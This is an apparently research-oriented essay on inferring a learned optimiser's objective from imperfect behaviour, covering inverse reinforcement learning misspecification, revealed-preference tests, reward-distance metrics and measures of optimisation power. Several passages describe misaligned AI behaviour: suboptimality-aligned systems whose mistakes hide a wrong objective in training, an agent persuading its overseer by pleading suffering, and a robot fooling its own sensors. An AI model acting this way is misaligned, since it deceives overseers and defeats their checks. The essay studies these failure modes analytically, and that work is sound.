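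We could tell them apart if we knew her algorithm. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. The weights of a trained network have no names, so a researcher must first find out what an internal quantity represents before treating it as a score.

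### What known mistakes reveal

Suppose the observer knows that a model follows the softmax rule and can see how often it picks each candidate. Then for any two candidates,

ln(probability of σ₁ / probability of σ₂) = β(g(σ₁) − g(σ₂))

because the constant Z cancels. The frequencies therefore determine βg up to an added constant. In the three-candidate example, a, c and b have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so βg falls by 1 from a to c and by 1 again from c to b. The scores could be 3, 2 and 1 with β = 1, or 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 with β = 5. They could also be −3, −2 and −1 with β = −1, which is the negated pair.

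Mistakes of a known kind help us identify the objective. If an exact optimiser always picks a, we learn only that a scores highest. With the softmax chooser, we can also estimate how far apart the scores are from how often it makes each error.

Usually, though, the observer sees only outputs. The model goes left with probability 0.755, so the same calculation gives left a lead of 1.13, which is the gap in vₘ, the softmax version of the transported objective. The gap between the best candidates on each side is 1. To find this second gap, the observer would need to know how many candidates lead to each output and how their scores compare.

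### When the assumed kind of mistake is wrong

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in the observer's assumptions are harmless. They call a rule that turns reward functions into policies a behavioural model. The system follows one such model, and the observer interprets its behaviour using another. The observer's model is robust to this error if every reward function the observer could infer with it is equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if the same policies are optimal under both or, more strictly, if both rank all policies in the same order.

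Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first change multiplies the reward by a positive number. The second redistributes reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. The third, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount rate, the factor by which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward.

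According to one of their lemmas, an error is harmless exactly when it has the same effect as replacing the true reward function with an equivalent one before the system chooses. By this test, it is safer to assume softmax choice than exact optimality. For a softmax chooser, a wrong β is harmless, since doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. But if the observer assumes exact optimality, no departure from it is harmless, because replacing the reward function with one that has the same optimal policies leaves an exact optimiser's behaviour unchanged.

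Softmax choice is still sensitive to other errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a 2024 paper, shows that a very wide class of behavioural models isn't robust to any error in the discount rate, however small. Someone who assumes a rate of γ₁ can't distinguish R from R + γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because both produce the same behaviour at that rate. If the true rate is γ₂, only adding γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves behaviour unchanged, so there is a remainder of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′). Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can be much larger than R even when the two rates are almost equal.

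The paper has a similar result for errors about how actions change the environment. An observer who assumes a system's beliefs are true when interpreting its behaviour makes this kind of error whenever the system is wrong about its surroundings.

These are worst-case results, so an inferred reward function can be badly wrong but needn't be. The longer treatment in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them. It also cites work by Freedman and colleagues on observers who are wrong about which options the agent was choosing between (Σ in the notation used here), an error that can be catastrophic.

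For example, if a model never examines a and always picks c, an observer who assumes softmax choice over all three candidates will conclude that c scores higher than a. Each further observation of c makes the observer more confident, because random errors should eventually have produced an a.

### Learning the mistakes from examples

One can learn the kind of mistake from examples instead of assuming it. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who likes to walk to the grocery shop through a park to the north, although a route that starts eastwards takes just as long. The person's workplace is as far away as the shop. If the person sets off eastwards, an observer who assumes only that the person walks efficiently can't tell whether they are going to the shop or to work. An observer who has seen their earlier walks will guess that they are going to work.

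GRAIL trains a separate network for each possible goal to imitate demonstrations by an agent pursuing that goal, including the agent's habits and errors. Given part of a new path, it compares the observed actions with those each network predicts and picks the goal whose network matches best. Elhadad and colleagues tested it on a nine-by-nine grid with up to six goals and on a simulated robot arm with up to four. They measured accuracy by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications. When the agent on the grid had a systematic preference among equally short routes, GRAIL scored almost perfectly, while an older kind of method, which learns an efficient policy for each goal, scored 0.3 to 0.5. GRAIL's advantage was about 0.1 to 0.3 for suboptimal paths on the grid and up to 0.4 for noisy movements of the arm. With clean, optimal movements of the arm, it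 did about as well as the older method or slightly worse.

A consistent bias can make a goal easier to recognise. But GRAIL requires a fixed list of goals, as well as demonstrations labelled with the goal behind each one. Nobody has such labels for a mesa-optimizer, because its objective is what we are trying to find.

### The economists' test of consistency

Without a theory of mistakes, economists can test whether any reasonable objective could account for a set of choices and, if none could, measure how far the choices fall short. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) states Afriat's theorem that a well-behaved utility function fits the purchases if and only if these revealed preferences satisfy a condition that excludes cycles.

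*On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example with two purchases, adapted here by multiplying the quantities by ten and naming the goods. On Monday apples cost 0.50 and pears 1, and a shopper spends 10 on four apples and eight pears. On Tuesday apples cost 1 and pears 0.50, and the shopper spends 10 on ten apples. The ten apples would have cost only 5 on Monday, so the shopper seems to prefer the mixed basket. But the mixed basket would have cost only 8 on Tuesday, so the shopper seems to prefer the apples. No utility function that values having more can fit both choices.

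Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the conflict is. For a chosen fraction e, a purchase reveals a preference only over baskets that cost at most e times what the shopper spent. At e = 0.9, both comparisons count and the conflict remains. Once e falls below 0.8, Tuesday's comparison no longer counts, because the mixed basket costs 8 of the 10 spent, and the conflict disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, and perfectly consistent choices get 1.

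Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability*, interpret the index as cost inefficiency, meaning that the shopper spends more than necessary to reach certain levels of utility. Echenique warns against the looser claim that a shopper with an index of 0.8 wastes 20% of the money. In his example, buying each basket on the other day would have cost 13 instead of 20, a saving of 35%. In another example, Alice follows one set of preferences in nine periods out of ten while Bob alternates between two, yet both get 0.8. This is because the index depends on how bad the conflicts are, not on how often they occur. The ε of ε-optimality has the same weakness. Murphy and Banerjee (2025), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, identify conditions under which the index is 1 although the choices violate the axioms.

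A bigger limitation for trained networks is that the index measures inconsistency, so it misses mistakes that are consistent. A shopper who buys only pears because she falsely believes they cure colds scores 1. The method also requires the economist to know what the shopper could afford and to assume that the same utility function applies every day. An observer of a network may not know which candidates it could have chosen. And if the mesa-objective gₓ can change freely with the input x, choices on different inputs can never conflict.

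### Predicting decisions in a new environment

Observers may care more about predicting what the system will do next than about identifying its objective. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask which decisions an observer can rule out in a changed environment after watching the system in the original one. They start with generous assumptions. The system behaves as if it had a causal model of the world and always maximises expected utility according to that model. It correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment, a condition they call grounding. The observer can also see how much utility each outcome brings.

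In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and gets a utility of 1 if a marker indicates health. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. One causal model that fits the original data gives treatment 1 an 80% chance of success in these patients and treatment 0 a 20% chance. Another model that fits the same data gives treatment 1 a 40% chance and treatment 0 an 80% chance. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so can't tell which treatment it will prefer, even though the AI makes no mistakes in maximising its utility.

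Bellot and colleagues use the data to calculate a lower bound on each treatment's advantage in expected utility over the other. A treatment can be ruled out only if the other's lower bound is above zero. With no information, both bounds would be −1.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI predicts the original environment exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
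| Its predictions may be off by up to 0.1 (total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Its own measure of health agrees with the marker at least 90% of the time when the marker indicates health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Its own measure of health may be unrelated to the marker | −1 | −1 |

In the last two rows, the AI may have internalised an objective different from the one the observer sees. To allow for approximate maximisation, Bellot and colleagues suppose that the AI reliably rejects an option only if another is better by more than a margin λ. The observer can then rule out a decision only if the relevant bound is above λ. The idea comes from the economist Dziewulski, who also interprets Afriat's index as a failure to distinguish between similar options.

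Grounding in several environments gives tighter bounds. But if the AI learns that something about a variable has changed but not how, no amount of data on its earlier behaviour can rule out any decision.

This result is more useful than a bare impossibility theorem because it quantifies how much each assumption contributes. But we can't infer λ or the 90% figure from behaviour in the original environment, so they are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A margin is also a better fit for a system that can't distinguish similar options than for one with a blind spot, which may pass over a much better option every time.

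### Known goals reveal beliefs

Inference becomes much easier when the goal is known. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. They assume that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it fully, and that for every such goal the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

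An observer can then work out how the environment behaves by watching the agent. The method is to offer goals of the form "achieve this or that" and see which alternative the agent goes for, since a competent agent favours the one that is more likely to succeed. Let T be the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another. The observer's estimate satisfies

|estimate − T| ≤ √( 2T(1 − T) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

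For T = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. So an agent that may succeed only half as often as the best possible agent still reveals a fairly accurate model of its environment, if it can handle long sequences. If the agent can handle only goals about the immediate next state, its behaviour may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing in this case. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

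The theorem also applies to an agent with false beliefs, if its behaviour is nearly optimal according to its own model of the world. The method then recovers that model, including its errors. This would be a good way to discover what a system is mistaken about, but only if the system pursues the goals it is given, because the method needs the goal to infer the beliefs. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can infer the goal but needs to know the beliefs, so neither method is enough if a mesa-optimizer's goal and beliefs are both unknown.

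### Mistakes that keep a system well behaved

In suboptimality alignment, mistakes hide a wrong objective during training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt, so it cleans diligently, scores well on the base objective, and looks just like a robot whose objective is a clean room.

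Two planner-reward pairs fit this behaviour: a planner with the false belief and a reward for less stuff, or a planner with true beliefs and a reward for a clean room. Suppose the robot learns during deployment that cleaning only moves the dirt from the floor to the bin. A robot whose objective is less stuff would stop cleaning, because cleaning doesn't reduce the amount of stuff, while one whose objective is a clean room would carry on.

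*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that when two theories will always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which is right. It does matter for the robot, because the two pairs agree only as long as the planner stays the same, and developers routinely try to make systems better informed and better at planning.

The assumptions behind the other methods can also fail for the robot. Grounding excludes the robot if the total amount of stuff is one of the variables in question, because the robot is wrong about how cleaning affects that total. An observer who assumes random errors will also be misled, because the robot makes the same mistake every time. Consistent mistakes are to be expected in a suboptimality-aligned system, since training selects for mistakes that lead to good scores on the base objective.

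A misaligned system can behave well without holding a false belief. Hubinger and colleagues also describe an environment with a simple strategy that serves both the base objective and the mesa-objective, and a complicated one that serves only the mesa-objective. The system behaves well until it has run long enough to find the complicated strategy.

Developers could test whether a system has the right objective by correcting a belief or allowing more search time in a simulation, then seeing how its score on the base objective changes. Correcting a mistake should generally raise the score if the objective is right, but if the system is suboptimality aligned, correcting the mistake that keeps it well behaved will lower the score. The result would be evidence about the objective that the original behaviour couldn't provide, but only if the developers know that they have changed the planner and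 not the objective, which requires them to already understand something of how the network works inside. The test also covers only the mistakes they think to correct.

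## The outputs, and comparison with the training objective

The output map φ in the equation m(x) = φ(argmax gₓ) turns the chosen candidate into the model's output, and we can compare the mesa-objective with the base objective on these outputs. But we have to decide what counts as an output, and that choice matters more for an approximate optimiser than for an exact one.

### Words, answers and policies

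A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. We could treat the output as each token, the finished answer, the rule that assigns an answer to every question, or the change the answer causes in the world. Suppose the model picks the best token 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. If tokens are the outputs, it is close to an exact optimiser. If answers of 500 tokens are the outputs, it gives the best answer less than 1% of the time, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.0066. The second figure is relevant for a proof that a single wrong symbol ruins, but it would be misleading for a letter in which later sentences can make up for an awkward phrase.

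How much mistakes lower the average score also depends on whether the search chooses whole answers or smaller pieces, such as single words. Suppose an answer consists of two words, each X or Y. XX scores 10, XY scores 0, and both answers that begin with Y score 6. One model picks whole answers, and 10% of the time it mistakenly picks one beginning with Y, so it averages 9.6. Another model has the same objective and the same error rate per choice, but it picks one word at a time. It averages 8.7, because it sometimes writes X correctly and then writes Y by mistake, which scores 0.

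Longer outputs can change which behaviour is rewarded, even if the objective stays the same. Xu and Hubinger's post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* discusses an agent that always takes the action a human overseer would approve of most. A reader pointed out in the comments that if an action is a single word, the human has to foresee where the sentence is going. If an action can be a long speech, the highest-scoring speech may be one that persuades the human to approve, perhaps by pleading that the agent is suffering.

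### Objectives about different types of thing

Xu and Hubinger's Cartesian world models provide a vocabulary for these choices. A Cartesian world model separates an agent from its environment and has four types of object: actions (A), observations (O), states of the environment (E) and internal states of the agent (I). Four maps connect them. "Decide" takes the agent's internal state to an action, "execute" takes that action and the current state of the environment to a new state, "observe" turns the new state into an observation, and "orient" updates the agent's internal state. In these terms, φ is part of "decide", and the output's effect on the world is part of "execute".

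A utility function can be about any of the four types or a combination of them. Let cₜ be the environment state, internal state, action and observation at time t, and let T be the set of types that the agent cares about. The agent maximises

E[the sum over t of U(cₜ restricted to T, t)]

For a paperclip maximiser that acts through a keyboard and mouse, U is the number of paperclips in the environment. Twitch-bot can only twitch or not twitch, and its U is 1 if it twitches at the first moment and 0 otherwise.

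Suppose twitching presses a key that orders paperclips. The paperclip maximiser and twitch-bot then both twitch, and the transported mesa-objective, which scores outputs, ranks twitching first for both. If someone unplugs the keyboard and the paperclip maximiser notices, it no longer has a reason to twitch, while twitch-bot keeps twitching. So we learn little from comparing objectives over outputs unless we compare them on inputs where the same output has different effects.

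Xu and Hubinger also describe agents whose candidates are whole decision rules. Such an agent computes

decide∗ = argmax of U(C + decide), taken over all functions from I to A

where C is its world model. In the notation of the exact equation, Σ is the set of these functions, and φ applies the chosen one to the agent's current internal state. Any agent of this kind behaves exactly like one that chooses single actions and gets a utility of 1 for doing what decide∗ does and 0 otherwise, which is the bottle cap's objective again. The two differ only in mechanism.

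The framework assumes that agents maximise an explicit utility function. Xu and Hubinger think this assumption is productive because they expect many training procedures to produce mesa-optimizers that use explicit, goal-directed search. They acknowledge that a real paperclip maximiser could only approximate many of the functions involved, but the formula has no term for the approximation.

An agent's mistakes can also make it hard to tell what type of objective it has. As *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* points out, an agent that cares about its observations will act just like one that cares about the environment if it doesn't know that it can fool its sensors. For example, a cleaning robot that wants to see a clean floor will clean until it discovers that it could cover its camera with a picture of a clean floor.

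The four maps help to locate mistakes, because the post lists ways of improving each. An agent could clean its camera lens (observe), get more memory (orient), search a larger game tree (decide) or build itself an extra arm (execute). Only the larger search improves the selection of candidates, so a robot that keeps dropping plates may have a bad gripper even though its search is flawless.

### Systems that search only some of the time

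The exact equation describes a model that searches on every input. *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World*, a short forum post, argues that no feasible real-world system does this, because optimising every output directly would take too much computation. Real systems sometimes search and otherwise run learned heuristics. Their searches are also local. For example, a person might plan a trip from London to Edinburgh, but has no single objective pursued consistently over a lifetime.

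We can write such a system piecewise. Let k(x) be the mode that the input x triggers, and let h be the system's habits. Then

m(x) = h(x) in habit mode, and m(x) = φₖ(argmax of gₖ,ₓ over Σₖ) in planning mode k

When the system plans a trip, Σₖ contains itineraries and φₖ returns the first booking to make. When it plans dinner, Σₖ contains recipes and φₖ returns the first ingredient to chop. The system has no search space in habit mode.

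In a third arrangement, which the post mentions in a footnote, the system plans which heuristic to use. Σ is a set of heuristics, and φ runs the chosen one on the current input, so φ(σ, x) = σ(x). This φ depends on the input, but the dependence is harmless because the same rule applies to every input. A reasonable restriction might therefore be that φ may depend on x only through a short rule fixed in advance. "Short" is vague, but the restriction rules out a φ that maps an arbitrarily chosen candidate to whatever the model outputs.

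Formally, a system like this always has one objective, because gₓ may depend on x, so we can use the travel objective on travel inputs and the dinner objective on dinner inputs. Xu and Hubinger do something similar for akrasia, or weakness of will. They describe people who pursue outcomes in some mental states and act out of habit in others, and assign them a utility function over environment states, internal states and actions together. But an objective built this way needn't express any one goal. Suppose a system pays £60 to save three hours on a journey, and on another day walks an extra hour across town to save £5. It values an hour at £20 or more on the journey and at £5 or less in town. No fixed value of time fits both choices, even though each may be exactly optimal for its local objective.

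*Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* questions whether to say that such a model contains several mesa-optimizers, because this could suggest rival agents competing for control when really one algorithm optimises for different things at different times. The equations are the same under either description. They require the function k, which an account that lists only objectives leaves out. If a system has a harmful objective in one mode, it matters a great deal which inputs trigger that mode.

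Another option is to use a definition that doesn't require search. *High-level interpretability*, a post about detecting the objectives of AI systems, defines an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to a target outcome. In a chess engine, this is the function that evaluates positions, and in a thermostat, it is the constant representing the ideal temperature. The definition covers both planning and habit, but a constant contains less information than a scoring function. A setting of 20°C doesn't determine whether 17°C is worse than 22°C, so we can't calculate a transported objective from it without adding assumptions.

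### Judging a system by its optimal policy

Suppose the base objective rewards going left with 1 and going right with 0. The first system is the softmax chooser from the three-candidate example. Its objective also favours left, and its best candidate leads left, but it makes random mistakes and goes left only 75.5% of the time, so it scores 0.755 on average. The second system has the opposite objective, and its best candidate leads right. Its search never reaches that candidate, so it always goes left and scores 1. The second system is suboptimality aligned, because only the limit on its search makes it score higher than a system whose objective matches the base objective.

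Hubinger's definition from *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020) classifies the two objectives correctly. It judges a mesa-optimizer by the optimal policy for its mesa-objective. Becker-Kahn complained that the definition doesn't specify how this policy must relate to the base objective, but here we can take that to mean scoring well in training. The optimal policy is always to go left for the noisy system's objective and always to go right for the blind system's, so only the noisy system is inner aligned.

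The system follows neither optimal policy. In a footnote about a companion definition, Hubinger explains that the optimal policy is how an agent would behave if it never made any "mistakes". Skill is a separate property, capability robustness, which means performing well on the behavioural objective even in new situations. But knowing the optimal policy may be of little use for a system that never comes close to it. For example, perfect play is the optimal policy for winning at chess, but knowing it doesn't let us predict which traps a weak program will fall into.

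The division also relies on Hubinger's argument that a mesa-optimizer's behavioural objective should match its mesa-objective, so that aligning the second aligns the first. This can fail when optimisation is only approximate. The blind system's behavioural objective is to go left and its mesa-objective is to go right, but it is excellent at going left and as bad as possible at going right. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Demski considers judging a system's intent by the optimal policy for its mesa-objective instead. Capability robustness is then not quite the right complement, so he provisionally names another, inner robustness, which concerns the system's strategies for achieving its mesa-objective. Under this definition, the blind system counts as misaligned and incompetent, which is accurate even though its training score is perfect.

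Readers of Hubinger's post raised related problems. One asked how well an agent must do on an objective before we judge the objective by the results. A weak robot whose objective is to beat someone at chess will make good moves, but a stronger one might work out how to drug its opponent's tea. If we judge an objective by its optimal policy, both robots have a dangerous objective, even though the weak one may never do anything harmful. Another reader imagined a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI, and couldn't see in what sense this person lacks capability robustness. This is hard to answer because the post doesn't specify what performing "well" means.

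### Dividing one improvement by another

Another proposal uses numbers in place of a yes-or-no definition. It defines the capability of an optimizer as the average improvement in its objective over a run, compared with the starting value, as the length of the run goes to infinity:

C = the limit, as T → ∞, of (1/T) × the sum over t = 1, …, T of (L(t) − L(0))

where L(t) is the value of the objective at step t. The alignment of a mesa-optimizer is then α = C(base)/C(mesa), the improvement on the base objective divided by the improvement on the mesa-objective. If the base objective improves by 6 points while the mesa-objective improves by 8, α is 0.75.

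Suppose both systems in the left-right example start by choosing at random and then settle into the behaviour described above, and that each mesa-objective is scored from 0 to 1. The noisy system improves from 0.5 to 0.755 on both objectives, so its α is 1. The blind system improves from 0.5 to 1 on the base objective and falls from 0.5 to 0 on its own, so its α is −1. Because the ratio divides out skill, a nearly useless system with the right objective also gets 1. A system that makes no progress on its own objective has no α. The ratio also depends on units, so doubling every mesa-score halves α without changing the behaviour. The proposal's author conceded, in reply to a comment, that alignment factors aren't uniquely defined for this kind of reason.

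The proposal's example places the optimizers one level higher than usual. Gradient descent is the mesa-optimizer, and the person who runs it is the base optimizer. The base objective is the error of a language model, and the mesa-objective is the total size of the gradients, which gradient descent drives towards zero. A run that ends in a poor local minimum and a run that finds the global minimum both get their gradients to zero, so they are equally capable but differ in alignment. A run whose step size never shrinks may circle the global minimum for ever, which is a failure of capability. This clearly separates a wrong objective from a failure to optimise, but only because we can calculate both objectives at every step. For a trained network, we would first have to find the mesa-objective.

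The infinite limit is also a poor fit for approximate optimisation, because the first million steps don't affect an endless average. A search that reaches its best answer in a second therefore has the same capability as one that takes a year. The proposal calls alignment in this limit weak alignment, and gives the example of a system that optimises for human happiness but learns that people don't want their brains removed only after removing them. If the system later repairs the damage, the ratio is unaffected. Strong alignment would concern performance over the next N steps, which is closer to what a description of a limited optimiser needs, but the proposal doesn't develop it.

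### Distances between reward functions

Researchers who train systems from human feedback have a similar problem. They learn a reward function from people's choices and want to know how close it is to the true one. The usual test is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch how it behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this test can't distinguish a wrong reward function from a failure to optimise the right one. It can also miss a wrong reward function. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learnt to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

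Gleave and colleagues therefore measure the distance between reward functions directly. Their method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first puts both functions into a standard form that removes potential shaping, a change that leaves the ranking of policies the same. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). If the true rewards for reaching A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 and the learned ones are 2, 0 and 1, the standard form subtracts the average from each. With equal weights for the three states, ρ and the distance are both 0.5, although the agent behaved perfectly.

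A small distance limits regret, the reward lost by following the wrong function. Let R₁ be the true reward function, R₂ the learned one, and γ the discount rate. Then the policy that is optimal for R₂ loses at most

16 K ‖R₁‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

compared with the policy that is optimal for R₁. Here ‖R₁‖₂ measures the size of the rewards, and K measures how well the chosen distribution covers the transitions that the two policies make. The guarantee can be very loose. With 32 states, 4 actions and a uniform distribution, K can be as high as 4,096. If γ is 0.95, the distance is then multiplied by about 1.3 million times the size of the rewards.

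For a mesa-optimizer, we could treat the base objective as R₁ and the mesa-objective as R₂, if the mesa-objective can be written as a reward function on the same states and actions. But EPIC's bound applies only to exactly optimal policies. An approximate optimiser doesn't follow such a policy, so the bound doesn't cover it, even when the distance between R₁ and R₂ is zero.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this condition. Its method, standardised reward comparison (STARC), removes all three changes that leave the ranking of policies the same. It first removes potential shaping and any redistribution of reward among the possible results of an action from each reward function, then divides by the size of what is left, and then measures the distance between the two results. The distance is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. In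 the version that *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses, a distance near 1 means nearly opposite rankings, and almost all pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5.

Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under R₁ and R₂, and let d be the STARC distance. If J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (range of J₁) × d

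where U is a constant and the range is the gap between the best and worst policies. Neither policy has to be optimal. Skalse and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction: for any two reward functions, there are policies that meet the condition and lose at least a fixed multiple of d. A large distance therefore always means that some switch of policies that R₂ favours would be costly. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a STARC metric and 0.778 for EPIC, although these tests measured regret only for optimal policies. Unlike EPIC, STARC depends on how actions change the environment, so a distance calculated for the training environment may not hold elsewhere.

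The condition J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) still requires the system to do at least as well by its own objective as the policy we compare it with. An exact optimiser always meets it, but the noisy system doesn't if we compare it with always going left. We can add a term for the shortfall. Let η be J₂(π₁) − J₂(π₂) divided by the range of J₂. If the metric standardises reward functions by dividing by the range, then

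J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ (range of J₁) × (U × d + η)

This holds because switching from π₁ to π₂ loses η by the system's own objective and, once both objectives are on the same scale, the loss by the training objective differs from η by at most U × d.

The extended bound separates a wrong objective from poor optimisation. It is exact for the noisy system, where d is 0, η is 0.245, and the loss compared with always going left is also 0.245. It is useless for the blind system. If we also measure the final distance by the range, U is 1 and d is 2, so the bound allows a loss of 2 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the system loses nothing. Because the bound adds the two defects together, it can't describe a system in which one cancels the other.

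When a system's objective is wrong, less exact selection can improve its training score. Suppose the system's objective gives right 2 and left 1, the training objective gives right 0 and left 1, and there is one candidate for each direction. An exact optimiser always goes right and scores 0 in training, while a softmax chooser with β = 1 goes left 27% of the time and scores 0.27 on average. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) has a related result about language models that generate several answers and choose one using an imperfect reward model. The bound on regret for always taking the top-scoring answer grows with the largest error in the reward model. When taking the top answer over-optimises the reward model, a softer choice has a tighter bound. This is consistent with the example, though a tighter bound doesn't prove that regret is lower.

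### Training is approximate too

All these comparisons use the base objective as a fixed standard, but training only approximately optimises the base objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use a standard decomposition to show where a trained model falls short. It compares four models by their loss on the real distribution of inputs: f∗, the best possible model; f₁, the best that the network's design allows; f₂, the one that the design allows with the lowest loss on the training data; and f₃, the one that training actually produces. Then

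loss(f₃) − loss(f∗) = [loss(f₃) − loss(f₂)] + [loss(f₂) − loss(f₁)] + [loss(f₁) − loss(f∗)]

The brackets are, in order, the optimisation error, the estimation error and the approximation error. If the losses of f∗, f₁, f₂ and f₃ are 0.05, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.10, the errors are −0.02, 0.05 and 0.02, and the total is 0.05.

The first of the three errors can be negative, as the example shows, although Maier and colleagues state that none of them can. The model f₂ is only the best on the training data, so a training run that stops early can produce a model that does better on new inputs from the real distribution. The practical conclusion still holds, because a real training run will almost never produce the best possible model.

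Maier and colleagues also note that people sometimes call this whole gap inner misalignment. In that usage, the noisy system is inner misaligned because it falls 0.245 short of the best score. The blind system is not inner misaligned in that usage, but it is under Hubinger's definition, which does not count the noisy system as inner misaligned.

A similar decomposition could split the shortfall of a mesa-optimizer's search into the parts caused by good candidates that Σ leaves out, by inaccurate estimates of candidates' scores, and by stopping the search too soon. Developers can estimate a trained model's loss on fresh data because they wrote the base objective. To measure the mesa-optimizer's errors in the same way, they would need to know its mesa-objective.

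## Measuring optimisation from behaviour alone

An observer can often tell that a system is pushing towards some result without knowing how it chooses what to do. Several researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system optimises, using only its behaviour. Such measures suit approximate optimisers because they allow for degrees of optimisation, and they don't require the system to contain a search space Σ or an objective gₓ. But most of them need somebody to supply the objective, and those that infer one rely on assumptions about the system's mistakes.

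### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) scores an outcome by how hard it would be to do as well by luck. Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, starts with a set of possible outcomes and the order in which the system prefers them. If the system reaches outcome x, then

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as x)

If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the system reaches the eighth best, the share of outcomes at least as good is 8/1,024, or 1/128, and the optimisation power is 7 bits. The best outcome scores 10 bits and the worst scores 0, so a system that never finds the best outcome still gets partial credit for coming close. A random choice among the 1,024 outcomes averages about 1.4 bits, so a system that averages 1 bit does worse than chance despite its positive score.

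The formula takes the preferences as given. When they are unknown, Yudkowsky suggests inferring them from part of the evidence and the system's power from another part, then checking that the two together predict the rest.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, count a bit as one halving of the search space, and use bits to explain why varied environments favour search. Suppose an environment has N kinds of task, each needing its own policy, and training supplies P bits of optimisation. Producing a network that can search with p bits uses up f(p) of them, and training spreads the remainder over the tasks. Each task then gets

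p + (P − f(p))/N

bits in total. Let P be 1,000, and let a 10-bit search cost 400. With 10 kinds of task, a network without search gets 100 bits per task and a network with search gets 70. With 100 kinds of task, the figures are 10 and 16, so search wins.

The sum combines bits from training with bits from search, and an observer who sees only outcomes can't separate them. Measuring optimisation power therefore can't show whether a system is a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense.

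### Disputes about the baseline and the ordering

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count of outcomes with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some default action. Three bits of optimisation then means the default had a one in eight chance of doing at least as well.

Much of the discussion under the post is about this default. One commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the measure assigns vastly more optimisation to pressing the first. A taco is also easy to get in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score depends heavily on the surroundings. The commenter thought finding the right default distribution was basically the entire problem.

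Another commenter worried that someone who knew everything about a system would never be surprised by its success, and so would never count it as an optimiser. The reply was that the surprise is calculated as if no optimiser were present. This requires imagining the same world without the system, which is hard if one doesn't yet know where the system begins and ends. It's easier for a network in a test environment, because an experimenter can replace the network with one that acts at random.

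A result with many bits of optimisation is not always evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a case where any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

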